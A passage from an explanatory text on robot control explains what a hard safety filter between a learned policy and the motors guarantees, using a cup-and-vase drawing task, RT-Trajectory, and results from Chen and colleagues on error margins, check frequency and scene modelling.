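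Because the rule is explicit, a user can work all of this out beforehand, which isn't possible with a learned policy. The designer could also change the order, for example by making the robot stop and ask before it skips a segment. The published procedure doesn't notify the user at that point.

### What a hard filter guarantees

A hard filter is a program between the policy and the motors that checks each action against a limit. If the result is allowed, the filter passes the action on. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest allowed action or stops the robot. With a 5 cm limit around the drawn line, an action that would put the hand 7 cm away becomes one that ends 5 cm away. Unlike a guide ratio, the filter doesn't weigh the deviation against anything, so the policy can't cut the corner at (30, 12), however high a probability it assigns to doing so.

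The guarantee holds only if the hand starts inside the limit, the robot always has an allowed action such as stopping, and the motors carry out the action as computed. The third condition failed for the direct changes to the action in the table above, and the robot still broke a limit in 8% to 28% of runs. Chen and colleagues explain that the corrected positions were free of collisions but lay right at the edge of the limit, where the controller had trouble following them exactly. They list the same problem as a limitation of their own method.

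A filter usually allows for motor and measurement errors by enforcing a tighter limit than the one it has to guarantee. If the motors can be 1 cm off and the measured position of the hand another 1 cm, the filter has to enforce a 3 cm limit to guarantee 5 cm. It also has to check often enough. A hand that covers the 72 cm line in eight seconds moves 3 cm between two of RT-Trajectory's actions, and a filter that checks only where each action ends misses any deviation in between.

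A filter can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In one run that Chen and colleagues show, changing the action directly kept the robot clear of the obstacle but put it in a situation unlike its training data, and it ran out of time. Such failures reduce the number of completed tasks but don't weaken the guarantee.

The filter's protection depends on how it models the scene. A limit on distance from the drawn line needs no model of the vase or the wet patch, because the user took both into account when drawing. It does need the line's 3D position, which a single camera image doesn't give. A limit on distance from the vase needs a model of the vase. If that model is a cylinder with a 5 cm radius and the flowers spread to 15 cm, the cup can pass through the flowers without breaking the limit. If the filter's model of the robot includes only the gripper, the elbow can knock the vase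 over.

The two limits conflict when the line runs through the vase. The robot then has to stop, so the user at least learns that something is wrong with the drawing. With only the limit around the line, the filter would keep the cup on a path into the vase, or into anything someone later put on the line.
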